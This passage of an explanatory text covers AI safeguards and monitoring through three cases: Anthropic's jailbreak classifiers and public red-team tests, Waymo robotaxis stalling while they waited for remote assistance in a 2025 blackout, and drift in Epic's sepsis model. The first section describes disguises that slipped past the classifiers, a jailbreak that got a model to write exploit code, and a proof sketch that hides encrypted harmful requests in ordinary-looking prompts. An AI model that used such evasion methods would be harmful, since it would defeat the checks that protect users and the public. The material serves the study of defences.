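The researchers then built a more practical version, with smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and rules for chemical weapons only. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Refusals of real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in the sample of 5,000, which is small enough to be chance. The system needed 23.7% more computing power. The refusal rate was low partly because the rules covered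 only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's full range of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system guarded in this way. It held for five days, but in the last two, four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In total, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in deployment it could have fixed weaknesses as people found them. Even so, the version that had resisted everyone also refused nearly half of all traffic.

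Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from the prototype's testing against different combinations of defences. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because participants had altered the questions so much to get past the classifiers. Refusal training reduced this only to about 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier removed three quarters of the remaining harmful answers, bringing the figure to 0.5%. This may understate the output classifier's value, because the participants faced both classifiers at once. If there had been only an input classifier, they could have put all their effort into beating it.

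### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts with how attackers got around the first design. One classifier read only the question and the other only the answer, and attackers found ways to make each look harmless by itself. These disguises make the model less accurate because it has to work through them. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise and to 49% under another. The researchers took the difference between the two disguises as a warning that attackers could probably find others that reduce accuracy less.

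They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the reply a few tokens at a time, taking the question into account. This cost 50% more to run, so they put a cheaper classifier in front of it that passed on only suspicious exchanges. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because an alarm leads to a closer check rather than a refusal.

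Finally, they replaced the cheap classifier with a linear probe. While producing a token, a model computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight and turns the sum into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b).

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model already computes a, so the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate model.

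Checking every token also makes false alarms more likely, because a single high score is enough to raise an alarm and a reply of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 chances to produce one. The researchers therefore trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, and in use it keeps a running average. If a harmful and a harmless reply share an opening, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Their method gives most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so a harmless opening can keep a low score.

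In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. The table gives the researchers' comparison of the four designs. A serious jailbreak here is one that got at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give on more than five of eight questions.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
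|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in added computing is the best supported of these improvements. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add roughly 1% to computing, down from 23.7%. It also reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but much of that drop came from better tuning. The old design's rate was 0.073% after retuning, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

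The evidence on security is weaker than the table suggests. Participants made 198,000 attempts on the final system, over an estimated 1,736 hours, and found one serious jailbreak. At the first design's rate they would have found between three and four, so the improvement is a difference of two or three discoveries. None of the paid participants found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage design either, but experts outside the paid programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

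A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, and for a single question it is. But false stops add up in the same way as repeated attacks, and over a task of 200 queries the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9995^200 ≈ 0.095,

or nearly one task in ten. Real refusals are not independent. Someone planning a holiday may never meet one, while a chemist may meet many, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe was more likely than the separate classifiers to flag harmless scientific requests.

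### Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, has classifiers for a much wider range of subjects. At launch they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, went only to vetted partners.

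Because the fallback still gives the user an answer after a false stop, Anthropic could set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, and in biology the margin initially covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why harmful requests are hard to separate from harmless ones. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request for help with such work could come from a drug company or a poisoner. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional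 drug development.

The same arrangement applies to Fable 5.1 and 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Opus 5 now takes over for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity, while attempts to extract the model's reasoning get no answer from any model. The classifiers can cut off a reply midway. They also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. They target misuse by users, and whether they would have stopped Claude from reaching real systems during cyber tests in 2026 is a separate question. Security professionals can apply for access with fewer blocks through a programme that Anthropic (2026) expanded in October. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has a comparable two-stage filter, in which a fast classifier first determines whether a conversation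 concerns biology.

Fallbacks are a problem for people who need to know which model they are using. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the system refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Another safeguard, on requests about developing advanced language models, was at first invisible to users. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and would make the safeguard visible.

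### The withdrawal of June 2026

Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

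According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon jailbroke Fable 5 and had it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had intended the classifiers to block such requests, but says the jailbreak reached only into the safety margin. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

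This account comes largely from a company that wanted its product back on sale, though some of it has outside support. Asokan (2026), in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*, reports that the Commerce Secretary's June 30 letter lifting the controls also described the concern as susceptibility to jailbreaking. The government's AI testing centre examined the safeguards before and after the repair and, Anthropic says, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

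Anthropic responded by adding another classifier, which blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how much more often. Checking requests and replies could therefore stop this jailbreak, but only after someone had shown Anthropic what to look for.

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model, and that the same standard would stop every company from releasing anything. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to limit attackers, because they could get most of the same help elsewhere. The government still had some reason for caution, because the UK's AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short period of testing, and there was no agreed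 way to tell a minor breach from a grave one. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a scoring system based on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could obtain it. As of June 30, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

### What no fast filter can catch

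Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. Ball and colleagues proved a similar limit for filters, which are programs outside a model that pass or reject its inputs or outputs. Their main theorem is that, for any source of varied, harmless prompts, there exist a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

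The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set and slow to solve. One such puzzle asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder on dividing by n after squaring r repeatedly, t times. The number n is the product of two secret primes. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to do the squarings one after another, and the proof assumes that extra computers would not help. The person who set the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With n = 55, r = 2 and t = 10, ten squarings give the answer 16. Someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can replace the exponent 1,024 with 24 and reach 16 sooner. With very large numbers, the shortcut is still fast, and the long way takes as much time as the setter chooses.

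In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key, then hides the result in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and obey it, but the filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't tell this prompt from a harmless one.

The theorem depends on the filter being much faster than the model and having no access to the model's internals while in use. Ball and colleagues defend the first condition on practical grounds. If a filter were as powerful as the model, a company could use the filter in the model's place, and would then have to ask how to make the filter safe. They also proved a theorem about output filters that holds even when the filter is slower than the model, but it concerns outputs in which a puzzle conceals the harm, so that nobody could recognise it by reading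 the reply. They write that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise in the text.

The theorem proves that a model with undetectable jailbreaks can exist, not that Claude or any other model in use is one. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct is contrived. They answer that a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain also looked contrived until 2016, when attackers used it to steal more than $60 million. The theorem also has no bearing on how often ordinary attackers succeed. A filter that cuts the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% is useful even if there is some prompt it could never catch.

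The disguises that defeated Anthropic's first classifiers resemble the proof in that the model could decode what a classifier could not. That gap may widen if models become more capable while companies keep their classifiers small to save money. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers were consistently harder to fool.

The theorem doesn't cover Anthropic's probe because the probe uses the model's own activations, which may reflect a hidden request once the model has decoded it. Only someone with access to those activations can build such a probe, so a business that rents a model over the internet and adds its own fast filter is in the position that Ball and colleagues analysed.

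## Robotaxis in a city without power: Waymo, December 2025

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, relied on people for one of its checks, unlike Anthropic, whose classifiers are software and can be run in more copies when more people use Claude. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led Waymo's cars to send the people doing this check more questions than they could answer promptly. Nobody was attacking the system, and the cars' software already contained the right traffic rule.

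### What the cars were meant to do at a dark signal

A driver who reaches a traffic signal without power should treat the intersection as a four-way stop, stopping and then taking turns. Waymo designed its cars to do the same. A car may also request a "confirmation check" before it crosses, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first detailed account of the blackout.

The request goes to a remote assistance agent, who reviews the situation and answers. Agents do not drive the car, and its software can reject their advice. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo wrote that an answer takes seconds on average and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before the answer arrives. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's robotaxi regulators, that cars unsure about an intersection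 with dark signals wait until an agent deals with the request. Waymo had introduced this check early in its deployment, out of caution, and says that it worked well in smaller outages.

After answering one car, an agent returns to a shared pool to serve the next, so a small staff can support a large fleet. Waymo plans staffing from the number of requests it expects in each city at each time of day. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The number on the day of the blackout may have differed.

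### The evening of December 20

A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in nearly a third of the city. The utility says the main outage began at 1:09 pm, according to Smart Cities Dive, but Waymo detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon. For hours its cars drove through the dark intersections without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose far above their usual level, agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and hurried to park its cars or return them to depots. Waymo does not explain in its filing why the surge came so long after the first signals went out.

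*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes a passenger whose car kept moving through quieter streets, then stopped a minute from his destination at a busy intersection where many people were crossing. He spent about three minutes trying to reach customer support, then gave up and walked home.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the four-way-stop rule mostly worked. But the 829 cars in the affected area also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's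 figures. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that number probably refers to stops rather than cars.

At least three of the cars got in the way of emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars obstructed the crews called to two fires, one of which was the substation fire that caused the blackout. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets immediately, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

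### Familiar intersections in unfamiliar numbers

Waymo had designed for each of these intersections, but this time many more cars met a dark signal at once, and they all depended on the same pool of agents. Some distribution shifts lower a system's accuracy without any visible sign, but this one was visible because the cars blocked the street.

An invented example shows how a company could think it had plenty of staff. Suppose each of 10,000 cars has a 0.7% chance of asking for help in any minute, and the cars' questions are unrelated. An average minute brings 70 requests, with a standard deviation, the typical spread around that average, of

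√(10,000 × 0.007 × 0.993) ≈ 8.3.

If staff can handle 100 requests a minute, they will fall behind in only about one minute in several thousand and catch up almost at once.

In a blackout the questions are no longer unrelated, because one event raises every car's chance of asking. If that chance rises to 1.5%, then 150 requests arrive each minute and 50 of them join a queue. After half an hour,

requests waiting = (150 − 100) × 30 = 1,500

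wait for a new request = 1,500 ÷ 100 = 15 minutes.

The delay also outlasts the surge. When arrivals fall back to 70 a minute, staff can clear only 30 waiting requests a minute, so the queue takes another 50 minutes to empty.

A real queue might grow more slowly, since a waiting car sends no new requests and some cars resolve their own requests. But stationary cars create congestion, which makes intersections harder to judge and may produce more requests. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. If agents answer requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car to move while another is still blocking it. Smith suspected that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could cause longer delays than the shortage of agents alone.

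Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests, though several experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the agents. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

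### When the checker does not answer

The check on individual crossings had become part of the failure. A wait of a few seconds at a dark signal hardly matters, but when the wait grew to minutes, the check left cars standing in traffic, even if every answer was correct.

Anyone who builds such a check has to decide what the system does without an answer. If the only choices are to wait or to go ahead, waiting is better as long as

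p × H > c × w,

where p is the chance that going ahead would be a mistake, H is the harm the mistake would do, c is the cost of each minute at a standstill and w is the expected wait in minutes. For an office agent that needs approval for a payment, c is usually small, and the payment can wait all afternoon. For a car in a traffic lane, c is larger, and it rises when an ambulance comes up behind. A rule that suits a wait of ten seconds can therefore be wrong for a wait of fifteen minutes, even if the crossing itself is no more dangerous.

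If cars could go ahead whenever nobody answered their requests for confirmation, the human check would disappear when the most cars were unsure, and a mistake could kill a pedestrian.

The car could instead move somewhere it can wait harmlessly, such as the side of the road. Engineers call this reaching a minimal risk condition. Two other self-driving companies, Motional and Nuro, told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars enter a safe state if they lose the connection to remote staff. A rule about lost connections might not help with a long queue for remote help, because the connection still works, so the car would also need a deadline for the answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Markey's office, adds that the car may be unable to get off the road without the guidance it is waiting for.

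Smith wants the industry's technical standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Smith says that if a car simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at level 3 of the industry's automation scale, where a person must be ready to take over. Waymo classes its system as level 4, which is supposed to handle its own failures.

### Fewer questions and earlier warnings

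Waymo has since added an alert that goes off when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. The alert counts requests across the fleet without evaluating individual crossings, so it needs very few resources to run. On December 20 it might have prompted Waymo to act well before 5:55 pm. But acting early also means cancelling some rides during surges that would have passed by themselves.

To reduce the overload of confirmation requests, Waymo can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they request fewer confirmations. This leaves agents free for harder questions, but cars will cross some intersections where an agent might have told them to wait.

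At a hearing on March 2, 2026, city officials called Waymo's response times to emergency services and city staff unacceptably slow, citing one case of almost an hour. Waymo apologised and described new training for its hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic or its ratio of remote staff to cars. In January it had also withheld the number of stalled cars as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It published its count of stops three weeks later.

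Waymo called the blackout a unique challenge. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, disagreed, telling Axios that "California loses power all the time." Smith and Matthew Wansley, a law professor at Cardozo, have called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote staff and lost communications. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). The critics' case is stronger, because Waymo knew that signals fail together in a power cut and could have simulated a large one without putting any cars on the street.

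California adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on April 28, 2026, partly to carry out an existing law. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order, and report immobilised vehicles. The summary in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) doesn't mention a limit on how long a car may wait for the company's remote staff. An order to leave would also do little to help a car already stuck in a jam.

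More jams followed in 2026. On July 4, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks show, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Lurie then raised the matter with the state, according to Barmann (2026) in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*. In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after flooded streets stopped several cars, which then blocked traffic, Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

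Waymo's cars have also made the opposite mistake of continuing when they should have stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from May, concerns cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road, where they could lose control. Since November 11, California has barred Waymo from its freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reported that three cars had entered an active construction closure and that another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. An instruction to stop when in doubt might have helped in some of these cases, but it would have made the jams during the blackout worse.

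### Stopped school buses

In the autumn before the blackout, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but set off again too soon. Drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, and wait until the lights are off and the arm is retracted. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, opened an investigation in October 2025.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software is also designed to avoid delaying priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20 changed how it predicted other road users' movements. In some encounters, the software then calculated that the stopped car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path. The feature for giving way to buses predated the release but caused this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions.

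The first known case occurred on September 22. Waymo began installing a correction on November 5 and in December formally recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. A check before each departure could have prevented these cases by keeping the car stopped while it detected an extended stop arm. Each car runs such a check itself, so there is no queue, and the main drawback is an occasional needless wait when the software mistakes something else for a stop arm. Waymo's correction works in a similar way, by preventing the software from putting clearing the path ahead of staying stopped.

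Any such rule depends on recognising the bus's signals. On January 12, 2026, after the correction had reached the whole fleet, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up students in Austin, Texas. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

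This time the human reviewer did respond, and the response led a car that had correctly stopped to commit a violation. Waymo says its software can reject bad advice, but it has little basis for doing so when the car requested help because the software could not tell whether the signals were active.

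## A sepsis alarm in hospitals unlike those it was built on

Software that predicts illness can become unreliable without anyone noticing, because it keeps producing plausible scores. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-studied example. It estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of the people who die in US hospitals have sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague.

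Epic Systems, whose software many US hospitals use to keep medical records, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Every 15 minutes, the model combines items from a patient's record into a score between 0 and 100. If the score reaches a threshold, the model alerts staff, ideally before they suspect sepsis themselves.

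### The Michigan study of 2021

Researchers often judge such a model by its AUC, short for "area under the curve":

AUC = P(a patient with sepsis scores higher than a patient without it).

Epic reported that its sepsis model had an area under the ROC curve of between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) measured 0.63 across 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019.

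The model raised an alert in 18% of hospital stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

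### How much of the gap was distribution shift?

Differences between Michigan's patients and those the model had learned from may not fully explain its failure, because Epic and the researchers also measured different things. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a definition closer to the government's and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

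The original model also used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders them, the score rises, so the model appears to predict what the doctor already suspects. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test of this on 77,000 patients. The AUC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay, 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 before anyone had ordered a blood culture. This fault could have appeared even in the hospitals that supplied the training data, because it does not depend on distribution shift.

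Separating these causes requires changing one thing at a time. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of Epic's model on the same patients in the same hospitals, changing only the definition of sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used.

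Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, used one definition of sepsis throughout and found that the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across four health systems. The choice of definition cannot explain that range, which is nearly as wide as the gap between Epic's best figure and Michigan's. An earlier study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

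So the model's performance did depend on the hospital, but the drop to 0.63 is poor evidence of how much, because the definition of sepsis and the timing also changed.

### The alarm during COVID-19

A hospital's patients can also change while the model stays in the same hospital. Michigan switched off the sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many of them. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), attributes this to a changed relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that once suggested a bacterial infection could now easily come from the virus. In the notation used earlier, both P(X) and P(Y | X) had changed.

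Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks after that case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and having fewer of those healthier patients would by itself raise the share. But it could not increase the number of alerts, so the extra alerts must have come from new or sicker patients.

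This confirms the nurses' complaint about the volume of alerts. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. Many COVID-19 patients were gravely ill, so some alerts may have been right but of little use to staff already watching those patients closely.

### The same alarm, right 47% or 14% of the time

Even if a model recognises illness equally well everywhere, its alarms can mean different things in different hospitals. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients who set off the alarm, and specificity is the share of healthy patients who don't. If p is the share of patients who are ill, then

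share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

Suppose an alarm has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 10% of a hospital's patients are ill. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag 80 of the 100 who are ill and 90 of the 900 who are healthy. Of those 170 alarms, 80 would be correct, or 47%.

In a second hospital, 2% of patients have sepsis. Out of 1,000 patients, the alarm goes off for 16 of the 20 with sepsis and 98 of the 980 without it, so 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are correct.

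Two patients, one in each hospital, could have identical records and identical scores, yet one alarm would have nearly an even chance of being right and the other about one chance in seven. Neither record would show this, because the difference comes from the other patients in each hospital.

In real hospitals, sensitivity and specificity change too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) examined about 32,000 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Sepsis affected 7.0% of patients over 69 and 0.7% of those under 34. Alarms were right 13.7% of the time for the older group and 22.9% for the younger, although by the calculation above they should have been right far more often for the older group. The model wrongly flagged 32% of older patients without sepsis but only 0.8% of younger ones, probably because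 many older patients have abnormal readings for other reasons. A hospital therefore has to measure how good its alarms are, because it can't work that out from its sepsis rate alone.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and a hospital can retrain it on data from its own past patients. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, which requires signs of failing organs around the time of a suspected infection. The table compares the main results. The alarm figures depend on the threshold each study set, since a lower threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms.

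| Version and hospitals | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alarms that were right | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% | Wong, Otles and colleagues |
| Original, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% | Wong, Currey and colleagues |
| Revised and retrained, same four systems | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% | Wong, Currey and colleagues |
| Revised and retrained, Mass General Brigham | 0.89 | 82% | 11% | Dutta and colleagues |
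| Revised, not retrained, Tufts Medicine | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% | Tuttle and colleagues |

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison, because both versions scored the same patients. The revised model did better at every site. It also kept most of its accuracy, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests. Epic seems to have largely fixed the fault that made the original reflect what doctors already suspected. At Mass General Brigham, however, the AUC fell to 0.75 for scores from before doctors first ordered a lactic acid test, a common early step when they suspect sepsis.

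Differences between hospitals remained after retraining. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have needed an alarm threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia one of 37. At those thresholds, a patient with a score of 25 would set off the alarm at Michigan but not at Emory.

Tuttle and colleagues also question the usual way of scoring the model. Most studies judge a whole hospital stay by its highest score, although staff may receive alerts at any point during the stay. When the team judged predictions hour by hour, based on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and only 4% of alerts were correct. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for alert overload, lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later true ones.

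In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original. It is unclear whether either version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that linked Epic's model to fewer deaths, and they consider that study highly prone to bias.

### Comparing new patients with old ones

Hospitals can check for data shift without waiting to learn who fell ill. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried this with a model that predicts death within two weeks. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and reduced each record to the output of a trained classifier. A statistical test then compared the outputs for recent patients with those for earlier ones and estimated how likely a difference that large would be if nothing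 had changed. They repeated the test daily on the latest 14 days of data.

The method detected a change when one hospital began ordering different numbers of two blood tests, and the mortality model became less accurate for some groups of patients. It detected nothing when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage. It also did not detect a shift from COVID-19 when the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but the 14-day comparisons revealed one in April 2020. Retraining the model whenever the method detected a shift improved the model's predictions during the pandemic.

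A long window can average away a brief change, while a short one may contain too few patients. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* warns that even a large change in inputs may leave accuracy intact, and that misidentifying the change can make matters worse. If the mix of patients has changed but a hospital adjusts the model as though the disease had become rarer, the model's risk estimates may become less accurate. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* cites similar evidence from chest X-rays, where drift signals and actual performance did not always change together.

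### Calibration, and the wait for outcomes

Once a hospital knows which patients developed sepsis, it can check calibration, which means whether predicted risks match what happened. About 20% of patients given a 20% risk should turn out to have sepsis. This check needs a group of patients, because either outcome in a single patient is compatible with a 20% risk. The hospital also has to convert Epic's scores into risks first, since a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

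A common method fits a line to predicted and actual risks after transforming both:

logit(actual risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk), where logit(p) = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)].

Perfect calibration gives a = 0 and b = 1. If the slope b falls to 0.69 while a stays at 0, patients with a predicted risk of 80% have an actual risk of about 72%, and those with a predicted risk of 5% have an actual risk of about 12%. The patients are still ranked in the same order, so the AUC hasn't changed. A hospital that tracks only the AUC would miss the problem, although many more patients may now be on the wrong side of a treatment threshold.

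*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports something similar in a study of four AI systems that a large healthcare organisation left unaltered after installing them. The sepsis system's slope was 0.99 before installation, 0.86 in the first six months and 0.69 after that. Its AUC barely moved at first, from 0.80 to 0.79, but later fell to 0.75. The decline was associated much more closely with missing and late data than with changes in patients' demographics. This does not establish the cause, but it suggests that hospitals should monitor their record-keeping as well as their patients. Decline is not inevitable, since Dutta and colleagues found no drift when they checked the revised Epic model weekly for over five months.

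Hospitals can count missing entries immediately, but they have to wait for confirmed outcomes. In Kopanitsa's study, these arrived 3 to 14 days after a sepsis prediction and 2 to 8 weeks after a prediction by a system that supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics.

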